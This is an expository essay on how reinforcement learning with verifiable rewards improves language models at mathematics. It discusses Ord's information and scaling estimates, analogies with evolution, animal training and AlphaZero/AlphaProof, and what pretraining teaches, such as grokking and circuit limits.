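Suppose training raises the use of a strategy from 1% to 50% on each of three problems, and each has an overlap of 0.5 with a fourth. The odds of the strategy grow 99-fold on each training problem. On the fourth problem, they grow by a factor of the square root of 99 for each of the three, or nearly 1,000-fold in total. If the model would have tried the strategy there once in a million attempts before training, it now tries it about once in a thousand, even though it has never solved the problem. In a run with 8,192 answers per step, problems like this would go from almost never producing an attempt with the right strategy to producing about eight at every step. The model would still have to carry out the strategy correctly.

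If the strategies that succeed in training are wrong for a new problem, the same multiplication suppresses the right one. In the experiments, training on mathematics raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on a puzzle task called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9%, counting one attempt per puzzle. But when Qwen and Google's Gemma-3-12B were trained on the same problems, the training raised one model's score and lowered the other's on many tasks outside mathematics.

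Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found both effects in chess. They trained small language models on human games and then on puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The test puzzles shared no board positions with the training puzzles, so any improvement had to come through shared parameters. On hard puzzles, training sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices. Training also reinforced some wrong moves.

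A curriculum of gradually harder problems, like Jiang's proposed collection in Lean, uses the helpful effect. When a model solves a problem 10% of the time, about 57% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with about 8% when it solves the problem 1% of the time. The order of the problems may matter less once the model can solve many of them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Devvrit et al., 2025) reports that the curriculum mainly changed how efficiently the models learned and had little effect on the level of performance they would eventually reach.

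### Bits per attempt

Information theory puts a ceiling on what the trainer can learn from each mark. The average information in a right-or-wrong result is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

where p is the success rate. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, so a result carries at most one bit, and does so only when p is 50%. At 1% it carries about 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is the expected failure. At one in a million, the trainer needs some 47,000 attempts to gain a single bit.

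The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the information a model gets from reward with what it gets from pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimated that the next token provides about 3 bits through most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard mathematical problem might take more than 10,000 tokens and provide at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens per attempt, the limit is another hundred times lower. Overall, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of computation than pretraining.

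Rewards provide very little information over a whole training run. The 1.6 million marks in Cheng and colleagues' run contain at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes. At Ord's rate, 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text contain more than 5 terabytes.

Ord gives several reasons to treat such comparisons cautiously. The figures are upper limits, and a network may absorb only part of the available information. Partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt. The bits also differ in value. Whether a proof is correct is more useful to a mathematician than the exact wording of a hasty comment on an internet forum, which pretraining also rewards the model for predicting. His best guess was that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model in a narrow field but teaches it less about everything else.

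A small amount of information from rewards can improve a model a lot if the model already has good strategies to choose from. Picking one of a thousand existing strategies takes about 10 bits, while spelling out an unfamiliar proof bit by bit would take thousands. This fits well with the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the base model can already do, but it doesn't prove it, because a model can combine old skills in new ways and then learn from the result.

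### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord tried to measure how much extra training improves a model. His main evidence was a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. One plotted the model's AIME score against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against the computation used to answer each problem, known as inference compute. Both had a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step along it multiplies the computation by the same factor.

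Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying training compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for training was half as steep, Ord concluded that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. A later graph was roughly consistent with this: across o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase in training raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

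Ord then made a more speculative comparison with pretraining. Each major step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Other researchers had estimated that such a step improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times as much inference compute. The ratio from the o1 graphs implies that the same improvement would require about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

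The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because companies had started with almost none of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total bill. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. He also argued that much of the benefit came from models learning to use longer chains of thought, which customers pay for each time they use the model.

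### Replies, and the evidence from 2026

The most detailed reply was Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepted that much of the gain comes with longer chains of thought, but recommended treating the figure of 10,000 cautiously. Ord had read the slopes from a few points on a company's graphs, and the slope depends on the algorithm. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Costs also fall quickly after a model first reaches a given level. A score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December. Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year.

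It also pointed out that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Ord's ratio between the two doesn't apply to these tasks, because it describes only problems that a model can already solve by thinking for longer. Yet these tasks matter most to the argument over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities.

Ord's calculation about information also does not by itself explain his calculation about slopes. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic axis would lie further to the right but have the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if learning became less efficient as training proceeded, which longer answers could cause. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total computation grows with the square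 of that number, so 100 times as much computation allows only ten times as many updates, which would halve the slope.

Data from 2026 support the general pattern Ord described. Shen and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added roughly the same number of points, as long as the models were not close to the top score. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last. Microsoft AI (2026) reported a similar pattern for its model MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of training steps.

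They also show that the slope depends on pretraining. In the chess experiments, models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster during reinforcement learning. When Shen and colleagues repeated the test with a one-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, longer pretraining again led to higher scores and a steeper slope. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Ord's ratio from o1 and o3 may therefore not apply to models with more pretraining.

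It is less clear how much pretraining is enough. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining and found that it became effective very early. Shen and colleagues saw only limited gains from their weakest starting points. Both findings can be right, since even early in pretraining a model may solve some problems often enough to learn from them.

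A straight line can't continue forever, because no score exceeds 100%. Devvrit et al. used S-shaped curves, which flatten near a ceiling, to predict a run of up to 100,000 hours of processor time from smaller runs. The one-parameter model above helps explain this shape, because its improvement is slow when successes are rare, fastest at a 50% success rate, and slow again when few failures remain. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350. Their run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that included coding problems began to level off. The two curves were often nearly identical over the first 200 steps, so a short run is poor evidence of where the ceiling lies.

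Ord's forecast about the leading companies is harder to test. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that major gains were still coming from more reinforcement learning. Models have since solved research problems that GPT-5 could not, but the companies don't publish enough to show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, better pretraining or longer chains of thought. These sources also overlap. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models keep improving when they use far more computation on a problem than they used on any problem in training. If training on short attempts can teach a model to make good use of long ones, then the computation used in the training attempts is a poor guide to how hard a problem the model can eventually solve.

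## Comparisons with evolution, animal training and game-playing programs

Most of the comparisons in this debate are with successes. Humans prove theorems, breeders have transformed animals they did not understand, dolphins have invented tricks, and the program AlphaZero mastered Go without studying human games. Telepathy is an exception, an ability that would have been useful but never appeared. Whether the successes are a good guide to language models depends on what made them possible and whether training shares it.

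### Evolution never rewarded theorems

In the comparison with evolution, natural selection corresponds to the training algorithm, genes to the parameters, and surviving offspring to the reward. For almost all of human history, proving theorems did not help anyone have more surviving children, yet some humans can do it. Optimizing a system for one thing can therefore give it other abilities. This suggests that training language models on text and school problems could produce abilities that neither the loss nor the checker measures.

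Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, accepted in *Darwinism* (1889) that it had produced the human body but thought it could not explain the mathematical faculty. He argued that selection works by life and death, so it can't improve a creature beyond what it needs at the time, and he saw no point in history at which mathematics had decided who survived. The Greeks resisted the Persians through military training, and peoples with almost no mathematics later conquered Rome.

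Wallace also argued that mathematical ability varies too much between people to be a product of natural selection. He said that traits shaped by selection, such as running speed, rarely vary by more than about a fifth from the average. But he estimated that fewer than one person in a hundred had any real mathematical ability, and that a first-class mathematician had at least a hundred times as much of it as an ordinary person. He concluded that the faculty came from a "spiritual world". In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he had similarly argued that selection could have given early humans a brain only slightly better than an ape's, but that they had a far better one.

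Wallace's evidence about early humans was poor. He relied on reports that some living peoples counted only to three or four, which is evidence about their number words rather than what they could have learned. His argument from differences also fails, because modest differences in ability can produce huge differences in results. If one person gets each step of a calculation right 85% of the time and another 95% of the time, a difference well within Wallace's normal range, the second person succeeds about 260 times as often on a problem with 50 steps.

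The zoologist E. Ray Lankester (1889), in a review also titled *Darwinism*, agreed with Wallace that selection might explain the beginnings of mathematical ability but not its rapid rise in civilized societies. He denied that this left only supernatural causes. He argued that civilization protects individuals from selection, so even a useless variation can survive and spread. He asked whether a professor's mathematical gift was harder to explain than the nine-foot tail feathers of some Japanese fowls.

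The philosopher David Ritchie gave a better answer in *Natural Selection and the Spiritual World* (1890). He pointed out that Wallace himself credited reasoning, not instinct, for people's ability to cross trackless forests. A brain that could reason this way was useful long before anyone studied geometry. Language then let people store what they had learned and pass it on, even to other peoples, without any change in heredity. On this account, mathematics could advance quickly while brains stayed much the same.

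Wallace's mistake was the reverse of oofou's. oofou treated an incentive as enough to produce an ability, while Wallace treated it as necessary.

Ritchie's answer also shows a limit of the comparison with language models. Evolution produced a brain that could learn mathematics, which human cultures then developed over thousands of years. A language model gets that mathematics from its pretraining text, so it doesn't need a lucky by-product to learn arithmetic. The human case is more relevant to abilities that training hardly rewards, such as judging which new concepts are worth defining. It shows that such abilities can arise, but not that they are likely to.

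Evolution also provides evidence for the other side, since every living lineage has been under selection for as long as ours, and only one of millions of species proves theorems. Anyone who asks how mathematicians evolved must belong to that species, so we can't infer from our own existence how often evolution would produce them. Language models are better evidence on this point because several companies have trained models that are good at mathematics. But these models learned from much the same human writing, so they are not independent trials.

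In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen discusses Carl Shulman's argument that, with enough computing power, people could find AGI by running a very large evolutionary process on computers. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but he expects early attempts to produce almost nothing beyond what the designers built in. He also suspects that many shortcuts that save computation would remove something evolution needs.

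Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary System 2 Reasoning*, avoided this problem by starting from a finished language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They made many copies, changed each copy's parameters at random, kept the copies that did best on a puzzle, averaged their parameters and repeated the process. The 15 puzzles came from the ARC collection, where a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The average score rose from 0.60 to 0.86, and the evolved model beat GPT-5 on nine puzzles. However, the score measured how closely an answer resembled the correct one, and only three of the evolved model's answers had a perfect score. They also selected copies by comparing their output with the puzzle's correct answer, so the copies may have moved towards that answer without getting better at puzzles in general.

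### Breeding from an existing stock

The experiment with Qwen was closer to breeding than to evolution, since it began with a model that already worked. Benson-Tilsen drew this distinction in replying to Kokotajlo, arguing that breeders start from genes evolution has already optimized. For example, breeders could produce Japanese fowls with nine-foot tails by choosing the birds with the longest feathers, but feathers themselves had already evolved.

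Reinforcement learning could work in the same way if pretraining supplies a similar stock. Benson-Tilsen says he would expect AGI substantially sooner if developers could remix and mutate emulations of human brains. He thinks language models have something less useful. They can combine concepts in new ways and use them to draw conclusions, but the concepts are partial, come mostly from the training data, and don't adapt to new situations as human concepts do.

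In his lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert gives some evidence that the starting model matters, as the stock does in animal breeding. He cites a finding from MiMo, a model by the Chinese company Xiaomi, that the share of mathematics and code in pretraining limits how far reinforcement learning can go. Several developers also test the model on each problem before training and keep only the problems it solves between about 20% and 80% of the time. Similarly, a breeder can't use selection to change a trait that is identical in all the animals.

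Selecting from an existing stock can still produce something nobody has seen before. Suppose 100 genes affect how much milk a cow gives, and each cow has an even chance of having the better version of each gene. The average cow has 50 of the better versions, and the best of 10,000 cows has about 69. A cow with 90 would turn up by chance less than once in 10 million billion births. Yet a breeder who keeps breeding from the best cows can eventually produce a whole herd like that, using only gene versions that were present at the start.

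Skills can combine in a similar way. In the earlier example of a proof that requires 20 choices, a model that gets each choice right half the time completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each choice to 90%, it completes the proof about 12% of the time. Before that training, the model could already make every choice correctly, but it almost never completed the proof. So even if critics are right that reinforcement learning draws on what pretraining supplied, it can still add new solutions.

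The comparison with breeding is loose, because breeding mixes the genes of two parents, whereas gradient descent adds up small changes from many problems in one set of parameters. These changes can interfere with each other, as they did when training on mathematics lowered some scores on other tasks. A herd also runs out of variation, apart from the occasional mutation, once every animal has the best version of every gene. A language model samples its text at random, so it can always write a step that is new to it, but most of the unlikely steps are wrong.

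### The dolphins and the new tricks

In a popular story, a trainer gives dolphins fish for doing tricks, then decides to reward only new tricks. The dolphins run through all the tricks they know, become frustrated, and suddenly produce a series of new ones. If the same holds for language models, rewarding familiar successes would make their behaviour narrower, while rewarding novelty could teach them a general skill of inventing things.

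"The Creative Porpoise", a 1969 report by Karen Pryor and two colleagues, is about rough-toothed dolphins. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) describes how the work began at Sea Life Park in Hawaii in the early 1960s. Trainers wanted to show audiences the first step in teaching a trick, so they chose a new behaviour to reward at each of four daily shows. A dolphin named Malia then began to offer behaviours of her own. She coasted across the tank on her back with her tail in the air, and later drew lines in the silt at the bottom with her fin.

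The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who worked next door, saw this as a higher order of learning. According to Guddemi (2023), Bateson thought Malia had learned that her situation with the trainer required her to do something new.

Pryor's team tried to repeat the process with Hou, a young dolphin with no experience of experiments. They blew a whistle and gave her a fish for movements that were not part of normal swimming. When they stopped rewarding a leap that had earned fish, she still repeated the same leaping pattern 25 times over 12.5 minutes. On the 16th day she became extremely active, performed one kind of flip 44 times, and made three movements the team had not seen from her before.

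The story simplifies the experiment. The team had planned to reward a new type of response in every session but sometimes had to reward old ones to keep Hou working. Her new behaviours were also within the normal range for her species. Malia did things the trainers had never seen in any dolphin, but she had started before anyone set out to reward novelty. *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* (Holth, 2012) re-examined the 1969 report and concluded that it is questionable evidence that novelty itself can be reinforced. Animals generally vary their behaviour more when a reward stops, so Hou may have varied hers for this reason, while the trainers rewarded some of the new behaviours individually.

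Later work further supports the idea. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative and Cognitively Stimulating* (2024) describes how trainers taught 12 dolphins to "innovate", giving larger rewards for behaviours that differed more from the previous ones. Pryor and Chase also report an experiment in which budgerigars got food only for calls that differed enough from up to three recent ones. Most of the birds modified and recombined calls they already knew, but one met the requirement by pecking the wall.

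A language model lacks two things that helped the dolphins. An animal whose tricks stop earning fish tries something else, but when all eight answers in a group fail, GRPO makes no update and the model keeps sampling from the same probabilities. Dolphins also remember what they did before, but a model writes each answer without access to the others unless the developer includes them in its input, so it has no information about which answer would be new.

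A trainer can still reward variety within a group. For Natalia's problem, the checker could divide one point among the correct attempts that use the same method. In the batch of eight, the three attempts that halve 48 and add the result would earn a third of a point each, and the one that multiplies by 1.5 would earn a full point. The attempt that swapped the months would also earn a full point, because no other attempt made that mistake. A novelty reward for mathematics therefore needs a check on the reasoning as well as the answer.

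### AlphaZero, and which of its advantages proofs share

AlphaZero is the best evidence that reward can create a new ability. Google DeepMind developed it to play chess, shogi and Go, starting from a network with random parameters. The network takes a position and computes a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. A search then follows promising moves several turns ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays full games against itself this way. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves selected by the search and the results of the games, which makes later searches stronger.

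If reinforcement learning worked for language models as it did for AlphaZero, the base model's abilities would not matter much. But AlphaZero had advantages that are missing in most subjects.

The rules of Go are fixed and simple, so the program could generate as many games as its computers had time to play. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with text, which people have to write and whose quality depends on why they write it. The essay argues that language models will always depend on human contributions where much of what they must learn is human knowledge, but it distinguishes this from learning abstract logic alone. Formal mathematics is like Go in this respect, since Lean's rules are fixed and a computer can apply them without human help.

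The verdict is also certain, since a finished game of Go has a winner and a proof in Lean either passes the checker or fails. But a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the statement is false, whereas a lost game does show that the other player won.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and theorem proving has no equivalent of that opponent. A program that plays against itself always faces a player of its own strength, so it wins about half its games and each result carries close to the maximum of one bit of information. This is true even at the start of training, because two players who move at random in Go still produce a winner. Random commands in Lean prove almost nothing, and a theorem doesn't become easier when the program is weak. A proof also allows far more possible moves, since a single step can introduce any number, function or formula, while a Go board has 361 points.

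Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's algorithm to Lean, makes up for these differences:

1. It starts from a pretrained language model instead of a random network, so its first attempts already contain plausible steps.
2. A version of Google's Gemini model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. These range widely in difficulty and take the place of graded opponents. Nature Asia (2025) puts the number of formal statements used in training at 80 million.
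3. AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof of each statement, so it can also learn from false ones.
4. Each proof that passes the checker reinforces the language model, which helps it to solve harder problems in later rounds.

Translation errors do less harm in AlphaProof's training than wrong answers do in GSM8K. If Gemini changes the meaning of a problem, Lean still checks the proof against the translated statement, so AlphaProof gets a correct reward for a different problem.

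*AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a post by the developer Julian Schrittwieser, explains how the search treats a proof as a game. Each move is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. Some tactics split the goal into several parts, as induction does when it requires a proof for zero and a proof that each number's case implies the next. All the parts must succeed, so the search values the split by its hardest part. If it rates the two parts at 0.9 and 0.2, the split is valued at 0.2, lower than a tactic that leads to a single goal rated 0.5. This is similar to Go, where a move is only as good as the position after the opponent's best reply.

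At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

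AlphaProof also continued to train during the contest. It generated variations of each problem and learned from the ones it could prove, until it found a full solution to the original. This resembles Jiang's collection of gradually harder problems, except that the program creates the easier problems itself from a single difficult one. The result suggests that reinforcement learning can help a program solve a problem that was previously too hard for it. To confirm this, we would need to know how often the same search would have succeeded in three days without the extra training, which Google DeepMind's account doesn't report.

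AlphaProof's success therefore supports a weaker conclusion than AlphaZero's. It shows that a reliable checker and a wide range of problems can greatly improve a system that starts with some knowledge of mathematics. It doesn't show that reward could produce mathematical ability from random parameters, because AlphaProof was pretrained.

### LeCun's cake

At the NeurIPS conference in 2016, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake to illustrate the proportions of different kinds of learning. He said learning by prediction was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. A reward provides a single number from time to time, while prediction provides something to learn from in every piece of data. AlphaZero appeared a year later and was trained entirely by reinforcement learning, but it only played board games,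 where it could produce unlimited data.

Lambert applies the cake analogy to today's language models, with pretraining as the cake, fine-tuning on instructions as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. The analogy still fits well if the size of each layer represents the amount of information it supplies, because Ord estimates that rewards supply only a tiny share.

The comparison of reinforcement learning to a cherry fits less well if size represents computation. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning may now be more than a cherry, especially for models that work as agents. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts. For Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, this took 5 to 14 times as much computation as updating the parameters.

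The layers of the cake are also not fully separate. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first, and it learned to write long chains of thought. OpenThinker3-7B became good at reasoning through supervised fine-tuning alone, but its training examples contained reasoning written by QwQ-32B, a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. What one model learns from reward can therefore become part of the text that another model learns to predict.

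## What learning to predict text teaches about mathematics

AlphaProof and most other systems cited as successes of reinforcement learning in mathematics started from a pretrained language model, so how much the reward has to add depends on what pretraining has already taught. Predicting a page of mathematics well takes more than sceptics often assume. They argue that pretraining teaches only recall, because a network that predicts text learns which words tend to follow which, and more text gives it more to repeat without ever teaching it to work anything out.

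### Remembering an answer and computing it

Suppose a page contains "37 × 24 =" and the next token is "888". A network that has learned only that the answer has three digits has to spread its probability evenly over 900 numbers, for a loss of about 6.8. If it has also learned that a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 4 ends in 8, only 90 candidates remain and the loss falls to 4.5. Adding a rough estimate that puts the product between 800 and 999 leaves 20 candidates and a loss of 3.0. A network that does the whole multiplication gets close to 0, and so does one that has memorized this line. The loss depends only on the probability of "888", so it can't be used to tell the two apart.

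Memorising answers is often an easier way for a network to lower its loss than learning to calculate them. "7 × 8 = 56" appears on a huge number of pages, and a network can store it as a single association that helps immediately. Long multiplication needs several parts that work together, and those parts take up parameters that could have improved predictions of more common text. The incentive to learn it is also tiny. If one token in a million is the answer to a product like 37 × 24, reducing the loss on those tokens from 4.5 to 0 lowers the average by only 0.0000045.

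But a table of answers has to grow much larger as the problems become more varied, while a method for multiplying stays almost the same size. There are 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, which a large network could memorise, but there are 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers and about 8 × 10¹⁹ of two ten-digit numbers.

A network that has learned to multiply can handle all multiplication problems, however rare, including those nobody has ever written down. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that more text will cover the common patterns of language but always leave a long tail of rare ones out of reach. That is a good argument about a network that stores patterns one by one, but it doesn't apply to multiplication once a network has learned how to do it.

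Real models mix the two approaches. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another found its last digit using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combined these to get 95, without having stored the sum or using the method taught in school.

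### What a transformer can compute

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but only after the previous layer has finished, so the number of successive steps is limited. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this restricts a single pass to problems in a class called TC⁰, provided the network's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, using gates that can count how many of their inputs are on.

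Multiplying two numbers of any length is in TC⁰, so this theorem doesn't rule out computing 37 × 24 in a single pass. But complexity theorists widely believe that no TC⁰ circuit can keep track of five cups through an unlimited number of swaps, because each swap acts on the result of all the earlier ones.

Despite this limit, a model with dozens of layers could in principle follow quite a long game, because it can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Combining 1,000 swaps this way takes only ten rounds.

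Chain of thought removes much of the limit. The model can write down the order of the cups after every swap, and each new token starts another pass through all the layers with that order in the input. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of steps a transformer can write grows polynomially with the input's length, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

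This undermines the argument that the transformer architecture makes language models incapable of reasoning. A fixed depth doesn't prevent transformers from reasoning step by step, because they can write the steps down. However, these theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, not that gradient descent can find them.

### An algorithm that nobody specified

The clearest evidence that gradient descent can find an algorithm comes from a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how transformers trained on modular addition get their answers. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. Their main example used 113 in place of 12, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

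Nobody told the network how to add. It saw pairs of numbers as arbitrary symbols, and the loss depended only on the probability it gave to the right answer. The method that it learned works like this:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far the position moves for each unit. The network stores the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
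2. It combines the two positions with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This rotates by a and then by b. Going past 113 needs no special treatment, because 113 units always bring the position back to where it started.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
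4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the scores.

The last step makes the right answer stand out. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer to 100 + 50 scores 1 and the neighbouring answer, 38, scores 0.998. If the network uses the five k values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the correct answer scores 5 and 38 scores about −2. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relied on this method by removing parts of the calculation and measuring the effect.

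The network first memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. The circuit for rotation then grew gradually, while the answers to unfamiliar pairs remained poor. Much later, performance on those pairs rose sharply, which researchers call grokking.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains the delay. While both methods are present, the memorised answers add noise that obscures the general algorithm. The network already had the training pairs right, so training it to predict correctly did little to make it switch methods. But memorising thousands of pairs takes a more complex set of parameters than rotating a circle does, and training also included weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step unless the loss keeps it large. This favoured the general method and eventually removed the memorised answers.

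Networks also learn multiplication on the same kind of clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how a one-layer transformer does it. On a clock with 7 hours, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which include every number except 0. Since 6 is the third power and 4 is the fourth, their product is the seventh power. The powers repeat after six, so the seventh is the same as the first, which is 3. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 24 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. The network turns multiplication modulo 113 into addition in the same way, and then adds by rotation.

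Earlier researchers used a mathematical tool suited to addition to analyze networks trained to multiply. They found no clear structure, which suggested that multiplication used a different and less interpretable method than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* used the tool suited to multiplication and found a clear structure. Failing to find an algorithm inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't have one.

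These results show that training on examples can produce more than a store of examples. But large models may not learn most mathematics this way. The small networks trained repeatedly on one task, whereas language models train on arithmetic mixed with many other kinds of text. The method a network learns also depends on how developers train it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

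### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected examples of abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked, which they called emergent. One example was arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 across a wide range of smaller sizes scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If abilities really appear this way, nobody can predict what the next model will do from the current one.

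Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring had created many of the jumps. If an answer is ten tokens long and the marker accepts it only when every token is right, a model with 90% accuracy per token gets only 35% of the answers right, by the same arithmetic as for a ten-step proof. At 99% per token, it gets 90% right, so a nine-point improvement in accuracy per token raises the score by 55 points. At 50% per token, the score is only 0.1%, which looks the same as no ability on a test with a few hundred questions.

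"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic looked much smoother when nearly right answers received credit. It also reports that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two harsh scoring methods.

Their reply explains the shape of the curve, but something new can still develop while the curve stays smooth. In the modular addition network, the rotation circuit grew gradually, yet the network ended up with an algorithm it didn't have at the start. Harsh scoring is also often appropriate, because someone who needs the sum of two numbers has no use for an answer with one wrong digit.

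In RLVR, the reward is the harsh score, so steady progress in pretraining can make reinforcement learning workable quite suddenly. This may help explain Lambert's observation that the method took off only with the stronger models of about 2024.

### Which text helps

Language models seem to learn methods for solving mathematical problems from pretraining text, not just answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, presented in 2025, Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line, they usually didn't. Instead, the same documents tended to influence answers to many questions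 of one type, and they often showed a procedure for solving it, in a formula or in computer code. The estimates rest on approximations and cover only a small sample of the pretraining text.

A stricter test is to train several models that differ only in their data. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, adding worked reasoning to the pretraining data of only some models. Those models scored 19% better on average after all their later training, and giving the others more worked solutions during fine-tuning did not close the gap. They also found that variety mattered most in pretraining and quality in fine-tuning. One would expect variety to help in pretraining if varied problems make memorising harder.

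Including mistakes in the training text can even help. Tian Ye and colleagues, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, trained small models from scratch on artificial school problems. Some of the training solutions contained a wrong step, followed by a marker showing that the solver had gone back, and then the right step. In Natalia's problem, the solver might start to add up both months before working out the sales for May, then notice the mistake and calculate May first. Models trained on these solutions did better on hard problems than models trained on the same amount of flawless text. Adding the mistakes only afterwards, in a light round of fine-tuning, did not have the same effect.

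Textbooks and research papers contain very few such corrections because mathematicians remove their failed attempts before publishing, so training on more of these texts won't supply many.

### Is human ability the ceiling?

Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about how much this gap matters in a 2025 debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski argued that models had progressed from writing like schoolchildren to writing like graduate students, so it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped at around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because humans produced nearly all the training data. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as stated.

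But he thought that later kinds of training could raise the limit. A model that only predicts text can at best do what humans can write down in large quantities. Training on people's ratings of its answers raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Using a program to check answers raises it again, to whatever a program can test, which can be far beyond what any person can do.

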